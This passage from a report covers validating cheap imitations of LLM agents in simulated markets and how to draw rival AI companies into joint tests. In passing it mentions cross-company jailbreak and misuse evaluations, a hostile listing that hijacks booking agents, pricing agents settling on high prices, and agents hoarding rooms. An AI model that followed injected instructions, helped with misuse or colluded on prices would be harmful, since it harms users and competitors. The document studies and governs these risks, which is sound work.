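The first check for any design is how well the imitation predicts single decisions it did not see in training. Its score should be compared with the real agent's own consistency, because the real agent doesn't always make the same decision when given the same situation again. Niu and colleagues had the original TwinMarket agents repeat 1,998 recorded decisions 20 times each. When the agents wrote a new analysis before each decision, they scored only 79 per cent at matching their own recorded choices to buy or sell, on a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent. The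 imitation scored 73 per cent, six points below the agents' own consistency.

### Good decisions, wrong totals

An imitation can pass that check and still get the population wrong. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) describe Light Society, a simulator in which influential agents try to change other agents' opinions. They trained five imitations, ranging from a simple regression to a small language model, on the same language-model decisions. For the statement that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment, all five had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.77. F1 measures accuracy on single decisions and runs from 0 to 1.

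They then compared how often agents changed their minds. The best imitation was 8.6 percentage points off the original model's rate, and the worst was 19.4 points off. Ranking the imitations by this gap gave a different order from ranking them by F1.

The gap also depended on when training stopped. For a statement about building a city on Mars, one imitation's most accurate version had an F1 of 0.843 and a gap of 7.1 points. A version from three training rounds later had an F1 of 0.835 and a gap of 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting versions by accuracy, then choosing the one that best reproduces the population's behaviour.

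For example, suppose that 500 of the 5,000 agents in the hotel market reserve three rooms each and the rest reserve one. One imitation predicts a single room for every agent. It is right about 90 per cent of them, but its errors all underestimate the number of rooms reserved, and it predicts 2,000 guests without rooms. A second imitation wrongly predicts one room for 250 of the three-room agents and three rooms for 250 of the others. It is also right about 90 per cent of the agents, but its errors cancel out, so it has the correct number of three-room agents. If the three-room agents act first, it correctly predicts 3,000 guests without rooms.

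A later study, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026), used 9,455 recorded discussions among groups of 32 agents. Giving an imitation the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved its predictions of single decisions in all 16 settings. It also improved the forecast of the group's average opinion in 14 settings, but the improvement was clear in only six.

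In one setting with a Llama model, the error on single decisions fell from 0.183 to 0.145, while the error in the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.421 to 0.531. An imitation that ignored the other agents had the largest error of the three on single decisions, at 0.224, but by far the smallest on the group's average, at 0.171. Itkin chose this case because the reversal is so clear, so it isn't typical. On average, using the neighbours' opinions reduced both errors on new questions.

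The opposite mistake is to check only the total. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that language models standing in for people reproduced overall patterns of cooperation but not the full variety of individual decision-making. It concludes that such a model may forecast an outcome under familiar conditions but still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, an imitation of A that reserves too many rooms could offset an imitation of D that reserves too few. If the tester then adds a cancellation fee to see whether it helps, the two errors may no longer balance.

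The total must also depend on how the agents behave. EconAgent reported that its simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households with ones that decided whether to work by tossing a coin, and got −0.998. The correlation comes from the way the simulation calculates output, so matching it doesn't show that an imitation is accurate. Similarly, any 5,000 agents that take one room each will leave 2,000 guests without rooms when 3,000 rooms are free. The number of rooms under reservation five minutes after the closure would be a better test.

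Another useful check is to gradually increase the share of decisions made by imitations. Guan and colleagues ran a network of 10,000 agents in which imitations made none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the decisions, and the opinion curves kept much the same shape throughout. A tester could raise the share in the same way in a small hotel market of rebuilt agents, and stop if the results start to drift.

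### When an average agent is good enough

Some simulations don't need to imitate each agent, because one average agent can represent them all. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* argues that whether this works depends mainly on what each agent sees.

If every agent responds to the same public signal, such as a count of free rooms across the city, the remaining error is mostly chance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents, so using a hundred times as many agents cuts the error to a tenth. If the agents use five booking sites and each site shows a slightly wrong count, all the agents on one site make the same mistake. Adding agents to the same five sites doesn't reduce this error, but spreading them over more sites would. If each agent responds only to a few neighbours, the error depends on who is connected to whom.

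Itkin tested these ideas on responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions, with five predictions for spending and five for work. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. One failed prediction was that agents' independent misreadings of the signal would average out in larger populations, but the error stayed at 0.018 as the population grew from 100 agents to 3,200.

The cause was the shape of the response. Suppose booking agents reserve a spare room whenever they think that fewer than half of all requests succeed. The true success rate is 55 per cent, but half the agents estimate 45 per cent and the other half 65. Their average estimate is exactly right, and an average agent would reserve no spare room, yet half the real agents do. A larger population doesn't change that. Itkin gives the population size at which adding agents stops helping as roughly

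*N** = *v* / *m*²

where *m* is the average change that the misreadings cause in the agents' responses and *v* is the variance of that change. For spending, where the response is close to a straight line, *N** was about 25,000. For work it was about 29.

Itkin found this explanation after the predictions had failed, which normally weakens it, but the same fitted curve also explains the second failure. Itkin had expected the error to fall by a factor of 4 when the number of communities rose from 5 to 80. The curve implied a factor of 2.0, and the measured factor was 1.93. Agents in a rush on hotels may well have thresholds of this kind, so simulating each agent with its own estimate is safer than using one average agent.

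A good imitation can also fail because the simulated market around it is inaccurate. Itkin's imitation of TwinMarket's traders followed trends and copied other traders, as the originals did, but the simulated prices had none of the extreme jumps that TwinMarket produces. The jumps appeared only when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on the price. Similarly, a faithful imitation of D's agent will give the wrong answer if the copied booking site releases held rooms after an hour and the real one after ten minutes.

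### When outputs become the next inputs

Checks on single decisions usually give the imitation a correct history, but in a simulation it works from a history it helped create. Niu and colleagues' imitation scored 83.5 per cent when its inputs came from the original recording and 77.8 per cent when it used its own earlier outputs from the same day. They had sometimes fed it its own outputs in training, and without this the second score was 71.9 per cent.

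How far such errors build up depends on the market. Suppose an imitation adds an error of at most ε in each round, and the market multiplies any existing error by at most *L* from one round to the next. After *T* rounds, the total error is at most

ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1))

With an error of one percentage point in each of ten rounds, the limit is about 2 points if *L* is 0.5, because each error shrinks by half every round. The limit is 10 points if *L* is 1, and 26 points if *L* is 1.2. These are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

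In a quiet week, one extra booking today makes little difference tomorrow, so *L* is probably below 1. In a rush, *L* could easily be above 1, because an imitation that reserves slightly too many rooms can prompt other agents to reserve spares. The imitation is then least reliable during a rush, which is what the test is meant to study.

Errors don't have to grow, though. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, ran 10,000 agents through eight rounds of a public-opinion scenario, using approximations for most agents and calls to the real model for some. They compared the resulting opinions with those from a full simulation, using a score that is 0 when the two distributions match. The score reached 0.094 in one round but was down to 0.015 by the last.

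### Permission to imitate

All these researchers could query the agents they imitated in any situation, as often as their budgets allowed. A tester in the hotel market can't do that with D's agent. The tester could collect some examples by posing as a customer, but a customer can't make a hotel close or choose what the agent remembers. The tester will often have to imitate their own reconstruction of D's agent instead, and the imitation will copy any wrong guesses they made about D's scaffold.

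The provider's terms may also prohibit training an imitation of its model. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers bars them from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. It also bars them from reverse engineering the services. The agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a change to its heading in May that did not affect the substance. OpenAI's earlier *Business terms* (2023) allowed customers to use output for models mainly intended to categorise, classify or organise data.

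A formula that predicts how many rooms an agent will reserve probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a small language model that bargains like GPT might. Terms differ between providers and change often, so a tester should read the current version, including its definitions, and get written permission if it's unclear whether the imitation is allowed. D's own terms matter too. If D runs on GPT, OpenAI's restriction also applies to D, so D's consent may not be enough.

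### Correcting cheap runs with joint runs

An imitation doesn't have to be accurate to be useful if the tester can also afford a few runs with the real agents, for example in a shared testbed. The tester runs the real agents and the imitations on the same scenarios, measures how the results differ, and uses that to correct a much larger number of cheap runs. Statisticians call this the method of control variates:

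*Ŷ* = *Ȳ* + *b* × (*C̄*_new − *C̄*_joint)

*Ȳ* is the average result of the joint runs, *C̄*_joint is the imitations' average on the same scenarios, and *C̄*_new is their average on many other scenarios of the same kind. The best value of *b* is ρ × σ_Y / σ_C, where ρ is the correlation between the real and imitated results, and σ_Y and σ_C are their standard deviations.

In the hotel market, the scenarios might vary the size of the hotel that closes, the time of day and the number of free rooms. Suppose that in 50 joint runs an average of 2,600 guests are left without rooms, with a standard deviation of 300. On the same 50 scenarios, the imitations give an average of 2,300 and a standard deviation of 240, and the correlation is 0.8. On 10,000 other scenarios, the imitations average 2,350. Then *b* = 0.8 × 300 / 240 = 1, and the corrected estimate is

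2,600 + 1 × (2,350 − 2,300) = 2,650

The imitation runs show that the 50 joint scenarios happened to be slightly milder than usual, so the estimate goes up by 50 guests. The imitations are 300 guests too low on average, but this error is in both imitation averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The imitated result only needs to rise and fall with the real one.

With unlimited cheap runs and the best *b*, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the joint runs alone, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) sets out. So *n* joint runs are worth

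*n* / (1 − ρ²)

uncorrected ones. Fifty joint runs with ρ = 0.8 are worth 50 / 0.36, or about 139. In the example, the 95 per cent margin of error falls from about 83 guests either way to about 50. With ρ = 0.3 the 50 runs are worth only 55, and the imitations were hardly worth making.

The number of imitation runs is limited in practice. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with *n* joint runs and *k* extra imitation runs, the factor becomes 1 − ρ² × *k* / (*k* + *n*). With ρ = 0.8, 50 extra imitation runs raise the value of 50 joint runs to about 74, and 500 raise it to about 120. The first few hundred extra runs bring most of the benefit. The correlation is also uncertain when it is estimated from only 50 pairs. If the measured value is 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.88, which would make the 50 joint runs worth between 91 and 225 if imitation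 runs were unlimited.

This method works only if the scenarios differ from one another. If the tester repeats the same closure 50 times, the real results vary only because the agents' output varies from run to run. The imitations' random draws are independent of that variation, so the correlation between the real and imitated results will be close to zero.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, they combined 138 real drives at intersections with simulations of the same drives and 781 further simulations. Simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle agreed so closely that the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. For the robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3 per cent. Training a second model to predict the real result from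 the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used up 50 of the 200 real tests, and the variance still fell by only about 6 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues apply a similar idea to language-model agents, but correct decisions instead of whole runs. In each round, their system calls the real model for a selection of agents and gives similar responses to agents like them. It then calls the model for a random sample of the remaining agents, measures how wrong the copied responses were, and adjusts the total. With 12,300 calls both with and without the adjustment, the adjustment cut the final gap from a full simulation from 0.075 to 0.019.

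The method also scales to 10 million agents. A simulation of that size over eight rounds needed about 210,000 calls instead of 80 million, though the final gap was larger, at 0.094. With 10,000 agents, trained imitations adapted from Light Society had a gap of 0.166, against 0.014 for this method, but used fewer than half as many calls. When every method had the same budget, an imitation that learned during the run came close, at 0.017 against 0.011. The method corrects only the reported total, so agents still carry wrong responses into the next round. In the hotel market, the tester would need D's real agent available to answer sample questions throughout the run.

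### Rare collapses, new versions and absent providers

The correction improves the estimate of an average, which a rare disaster barely changes. Suppose that in one scenario in 1,000 the booking site fails under the load and all 5,000 guests are left without rooms. This adds only two or three guests to the average of 2,650. The 50 joint runs also have a 95 per cent chance of including no such collapse. The tester would then have no evidence about whether the imitations predict collapses correctly, and a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary days wouldn't provide any. Even with no collapse in 50 runs, the true rate of collapse could be as high as 5.8 per cent.

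A tester can use runs with imitated agents to look for dangerous scenarios, then test those in the joint runs. The simple formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, so each result needs a weight that reflects how common its scenario is. Luo and colleagues suggest this kind of weighting as future work. The search can find only collapses that occur with both the imitations and the real agents. If the imitated agents never retry a failed request, no number of runs with them will reveal that thousands of retries can bring the site down.

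A correction can go out of date when a company changes its model. Suppose C does this after the joint runs, and its new agents leave 200 more guests without rooms. The corrected estimate still has a margin of error of 50, but it describes the market before the change. More runs with the imitations would narrow the margin without moving the estimate any closer to the new answer.

The tester may not know that anything has changed. The provider of the model behind TwinMarket's agents doesn't let users stay on one version, so Niu and colleagues repeated 128 of their test decisions four days later. The agents' consistency had changed by less than half a percentage point, well within what chance could explain. A hotel tester could run a similar check every week to see when new joint runs are due.

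After a change, the old joint runs can take the place of the cheap runs, since Luo and colleagues point out that records from an earlier version of a system can be used this way. Suppose the tester repeats ten of the 50 scenarios with C's new agents, and the new results have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones. With the other 40 old runs as the extra data, the factor is 1 − 0.81 × 40/50 = 0.352, so the ten new runs are about as informative as 28 would be alone. Ten pairs are very few for estimating a correlation, however, so the real gain could be much smaller.

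An absent provider is the hardest case, because the results can look accurate when they are wrong. Suppose D doesn't take part in the joint runs, and the organiser replaces its agents with the same imitations used in the imitation-only runs, which reserve one room each. The two sets of results may then agree almost perfectly, and the formula will give a small margin of error around an estimate of 2,000 guests without rooms. If D's real agents act first and reserve three rooms each, the true number is 3,000. Comparing the runs can't reveal this error, because both sets contain the same wrong assumption about D.

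## Getting rival companies to take part

If D's absence can make a joint test's result wrong by 1,000 guests, the organiser has a strong reason to include D. D has much weaker reasons to take part, because a joint test helps everyone in the market, including companies that stay away, while each participant pays its own costs.

### Why each company would rather stay out

Suppose five companies could enter their agents in a joint test. Each entrant pays 3 units for engineers, computing and legal advice. Its entry makes the test more accurate, which is worth 1 unit to each of the five companies, including the entrant. If *n* companies join, the results are

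entrant: *n* − 3

outsider: *n*

Each company that joins gives up 3 and brings a gain of 1 to each of the five companies, including itself, so the group is 2 better off. A company that joins alone loses 2. Each company ends up with 2 if all five join and 0 if none do. Yet every company does better by staying out, whatever the others do. For example, when four have already joined, the fifth gets 2 by joining and 4 by staying out.

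Companies could promise to join only if enough others do. Three entrants break even and four gain 1 each. But if the agreement takes effect once any four have signed, every company would prefer to be the one that stays out, which gains 4 without joining. If it needs all five signatures, no company can benefit without joining, but any company can block the test.

Regular tests make free riding less attractive. A company that skips one test saves 2, but if the others respond by ending the tests, it loses 2 on every later test. The company therefore has a reason to keep joining if it values each test at least half as much as the one before it. The threat to end the tests is hard to believe, though, because the other companies would lose them too.

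In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde presents a theorem that covers this problem. It applies when some outcome is better for every player than a stable outcome they could get stuck in. Repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract with payments can each make the better outcome stable. In the example, a contract that charges outsiders more than 2 units would be enough. Tewolde also had six language models play games of this kind, scored from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everybody does). The models averaged 0.07 without any such arrangement, 0.59 with repetition and 0.80 with contracts. Companies may respond differently.

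Real companies also differ in size. If they share the 5 units from each entry in proportion to market share, a company gains from joining alone only if it has more than 60 per cent of the market, since it breaks even at 0.6 × 5 = 3 units. Provider A, with 40 per cent, would receive 2 units, a net loss of 1. Provider D, with 10 per cent, would receive 0.5, a net loss of 2.5, although the test needs D's agents most.

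### Private risks and gains

A company will join when its private gain from joining, *g*, exceeds what it risks, *r*, by more than 2.

D risks embarrassment if its competitors learn about the three-room habit. Its agents may also reveal secrets, such as the highest price they will accept. The test also creates a record of what D knew. If a hotel later closes and D's agents behave as they did in the test, a stranded guest's lawyer can ask why D left a known fault in place. D's lawyers might therefore prefer not to look for faults at all.

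D may not want to fix this problem, because its guests benefit from it. If all requests in the rush are equally likely to succeed, each has a 50 per cent chance. A guest of D, whose agent makes three requests, therefore has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting a room, compared with 50 per cent for guests of A, B and C. If D's agents reserved only one room each, every guest's chance would be 60 per cent. Reid and colleagues warn that voluntary restraint fails in such cases, because a company that restrains its agents loses out to companies that don't.

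In return, D gets early warning of faults that could drive away customers, a better reputation, and perhaps access to a marketplace that requires testing. If early warning is worth 1.5 units and access is worth 1, D should join if its private risks total less than 0.5.

### Voluntary cooperation

Competitors sometimes test each other's work without being legally required to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the kind of connection customers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

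OpenAI found that the Claude models were at least as good as its own best reasoning models at keeping system prompts secret. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the limits a model was trained to follow. In a test for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

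The summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures in Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as an example.

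These comparisons are rough. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to mislead particular OpenAI models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. Jain and colleagues' experiment suggests how large this advantage can be, since attacks lost most of their effectiveness when resent to a different model.

The exercise is good evidence that two rivals can examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. But it required much less of them than a joint market test would. The models were already on sale, neither company had to supply a commercial scaffold or user data, and OpenAI's agents never had to deal with Anthropic's.

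Cooperation can also break down quickly. According to iAfrica, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests and alleged that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. But The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies later came close to a new agreement.

A permanent organisation would depend less on how well two companies get on. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch this body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public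 to join FINRA, but nobody has yet set out what the AI body could do to a company that ignored it.

李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the AI safety body's founders also haven't decided whether it will run tests itself. They don't expect Meta or many developers of open-source models to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the body will make it harder for newcomers to compete.

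Research funders can pay for work that companies have little reason to pay for. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, expects the market to solve some of the safety problems posed by agents from many companies and wants to fund research on the rest. Its call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, prioritises realistic testbeds, as does the Cooperative AI Foundation's call. It also invites proposals for connecting testbeds and checking them against data from real use.

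In the five-company example, a grant of slightly more than 2 units per company would make joining worthwhile for all of them. But a grant can't undo a leak, and a university with funding for a testbed would still need access to D's agent.

Voluntary tests are quick to arrange, and engineers who want to be there are more likely to be candid, which makes voluntary cooperation a good way to develop a test. But a company that suspects its agents of behaving badly has the most reason to stay away, so organizers can't rely on voluntary cooperation to include it.

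### A condition of entry

A marketplace can make joint testing a condition of sending agents to it. Reid and colleagues propose this for groups of organisations with a shared agreement. Every member would have to take part in joint exercises in an environment that approximates real use, and would share the results. The five companies will all join if access to a booking site is worth more to each of them than 2 units plus any private risks.

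Payment networks already require businesses that handle card numbers to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS, in order to accept cards. A network could likewise refuse purchases by agents whose providers had not taken part in a joint test, and that rule would cover many booking sites at once.

A booking site is also well placed to run the test. It can copy its own software more accurately than an outsider can, and after a real closure it can compare the test results with its records. If the test reveals a problem, the site can change its rules, for example by charging for held rooms, without waiting for D to change its agent.

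But the site has its own interests. If it offers a booking agent, it could design a test that favours that agent, or study the logs to learn how competing agents bargain. Amazon's threat of legal action against Perplexity shows that platforms and agent companies already disagree about which agents may use a platform. If the site takes a percentage of each sale, it also earns more when rooms are expensive, so it may not look hard for agents that keep prices up. An outside operator could run the test and tell the site only which companies took part and what the site should fix.

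A site may also lack the bargaining power to enforce the rule. If A's agents bring in 40 per cent of a site's bookings, the site may need A more than A needs it. If ten sites each demand their own test, a company pays 30 units instead of 3, which a small company may be unable to afford, so the sites would need to accept one another's results.

### What governments can require

A public authority doesn't compete with the companies, and it could require all of them to take part if the law gave it that power. The powers that public authorities have now are far too limited for this.

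| | What officials can obtain | Can they make rivals test their agents together? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary access to leading models before release | No |
| Britain | Models and agents that companies agree to provide | No |
| European Union | Access to a general-purpose model for evaluation | No express power; the rules address individual models |
| Singapore | Whatever companies provide under voluntary guidance | No |

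The American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but an October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. After that, a company might hesitate to show officials an unflattering result, even in a voluntary test.

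Britain's AI Security Institute began without legal powers to demand a model and has relied on companies' agreement. It has plenty of experience testing with other governments. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the institute and its American counterpart examined one OpenAI model before its release in 2024. A hotel test would instead need one authority to work with several companies.

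The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can demand access to a model to evaluate it. In principle, officials could obtain models from three developers and run them in one simulated market. But these powers concern models, so officials would have to write the scaffolds themselves, which would give them rebuilt agents. D, which builds its agent on another company's model, would usually fall outside the rules for model developers.

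Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for the companies that deploy them. In October the government added a testing guide for agents and a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). An accredited firm could run a joint test, but the companies would still have to agree.

Congress may give American officials more power, but progress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a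 foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so the government could not block a model over a rush that left 3,000 guests without rooms.

Compulsion also has drawbacks. Companies say less to an authority that can punish them for what it learns, and a national regulator can't easily compel a provider abroad. The Bank of England had long relationships with many of the firms in its exercise, but no regulator has comparable ones with the companies behind booking agents. For a hotel market, making participation a condition of entry looks more likely than compulsion to bring D in soon. Regulators could help by making sure marketplaces don't use the condition to exclude competitors.

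### When sharing results raises prices

A test that puts rivals' agents in one market can reveal information that rivals are supposed to keep from each other under competition law. Suppose agents for two hotels, H and K, bargain with the same guest. H's agent will never go below $120, but K doesn't know this, so its agent usually settles for $100 to be sure of the sale. If the test log reveals H's limit, K can charge $119 and still win. The guest then pays $19 more, even though the hotels made no agreement.

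Pricing software can produce similar effects even when companies don't exchange logs. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by about 36 per cent after they adopted pricing algorithms, which could not communicate directly. Those algorithms were not language models, but agents based on language models have also settled on high prices in simulations. Companies that used a joint test to tune their pricing agents might reach high prices sooner.

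The riskiest things to share are planned prices, discount rules, bargaining limits, and how an agent responds when a rival cuts its price. A report that C's agent confuses "on hold" with "booked" carries little risk. D's three-room habit falls in between, because other providers need to know about it to prepare for a shortage but could copy it.

American experts disagree about how much legal help companies need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel about agreements between competing AI firms to slow or coordinate releases for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption from competition law, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter indicating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement.

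One expert on the panel pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that officials could legally weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The court rejected that argument. A joint test restricts competition much less than an agreement to delay products, so it should be easier to defend if the companies keep price information out of it.

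Some senators want a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let these companies share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. An exemption for threats might let companies share a malicious hotel description that hijacks agents, but probably not records of how agents bargain.

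A neutral operator that publishes only combined figures reduces the risk, because no company has to see another's messages. The operator should also erase the agents' memories after the test, so that they don't use what they learned about one another's bargaining limits in the real market.

A sensible minimum for combining companies' data would be to meet four conditions from American health care guidelines, which other industries also used. Until 2023, the guidelines treated an exchange of price data as normally safe if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than 25 per cent of it. The hotel market would fail the last two conditions because it has only four providers, and A and B have shares of 40 and 30 per cent. Meeting all four would not guarantee safety, because the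 agencies have withdrawn the guidelines and a senior official warned that algorithms can now extract more from old, combined data.

A three-month delay also conflicts with the need for current results. If every provider changes its agent monthly, none of the tested versions will still be in use when the figures come out. The operator can avoid this by releasing different findings at different times. It could report a security flaw to the affected company within hours and the number of stranded guests within days, then hold back anything about prices for three months.

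### Agents outside any agreement

Some travellers will use agents that no company enters in a test. Anyone can download an open-source scaffold such as OpenClaw, connect it to a model and run it at home. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer and nobody can compel their owners to get identities for them. These owners have even less reason to join than D, because each would pay for the test and receive almost none of the benefit.

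Suppose such agents make up 15 per cent of the market. Even if A, B, C and D all join, the test can fully reproduce only about 72 per cent of random encounters between two agents (0.85²) and about 20 per cent of encounters among ten (0.85¹⁰).

An organiser can fill part of the gap by downloading the most popular open-source scaffolds and running them with common models. The test then uses the same software that real owners run, which isn't true of rebuilt copies of commercial agents. The organiser still has to guess how owners have changed the prompts and settings, and a few unusual owners could have a large effect. One owner might, for example, run 50 agents that each pose as a different traveller and reserve a room.

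Shared identity systems would make that harder. Reid and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that a booking site could see that all 50 agents have the same owner. They say agent identities have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that helped to make encrypted connections almost universal on the web, and think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to create one.

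Until then, a booking site can apply its rules to every visitor, identified or not. A $20 deposit for each held room would discourage D's agents and home-made ones from reserving three rooms. A ban on all unidentified agents would be harder to enforce, since many agents look like ordinary browsers, and would also shut out travellers who have done nothing wrong.

### Who should see the results

Publishing every log would help researchers, but it would raise the risk to each company and deter some from taking part. If everything were kept secret, companies would gain no reputation from taking part, and a marketplace would lack the information it needs to fix its rules. The companies and the organiser should therefore agree on who sees what before anyone knows how the agents perform.

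Each company needs the full log of its own agents. The marketplace needs to know about faults in its site and about behaviour that its rules could prevent, though not necessarily whose agents were responsible. Travellers can't do much with a log, but they could use a public list of the companies that took part. An approved researcher could examine the complete record on the operator's machines and check that the published summary is fair.

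A company should not be able to keep a serious fault secret indefinitely. Anthropic's draft bill would require independent evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A hotel test could use a milder rule that gives D 30 days to correct its agents before the operator informs the marketplace and the regulator. Without a deadline set in advance, D could keep asking for more time.

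The operator's independence also matters because most readers will see only the operator's summary. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators a larger role, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Under the draft bill, AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company could still choose a lenient evaluator next time. In a joint test, the companies could all pay into a common fund and let the marketplace or a regulator appoint the operator, so no company could replace an operator whose findings it disliked.
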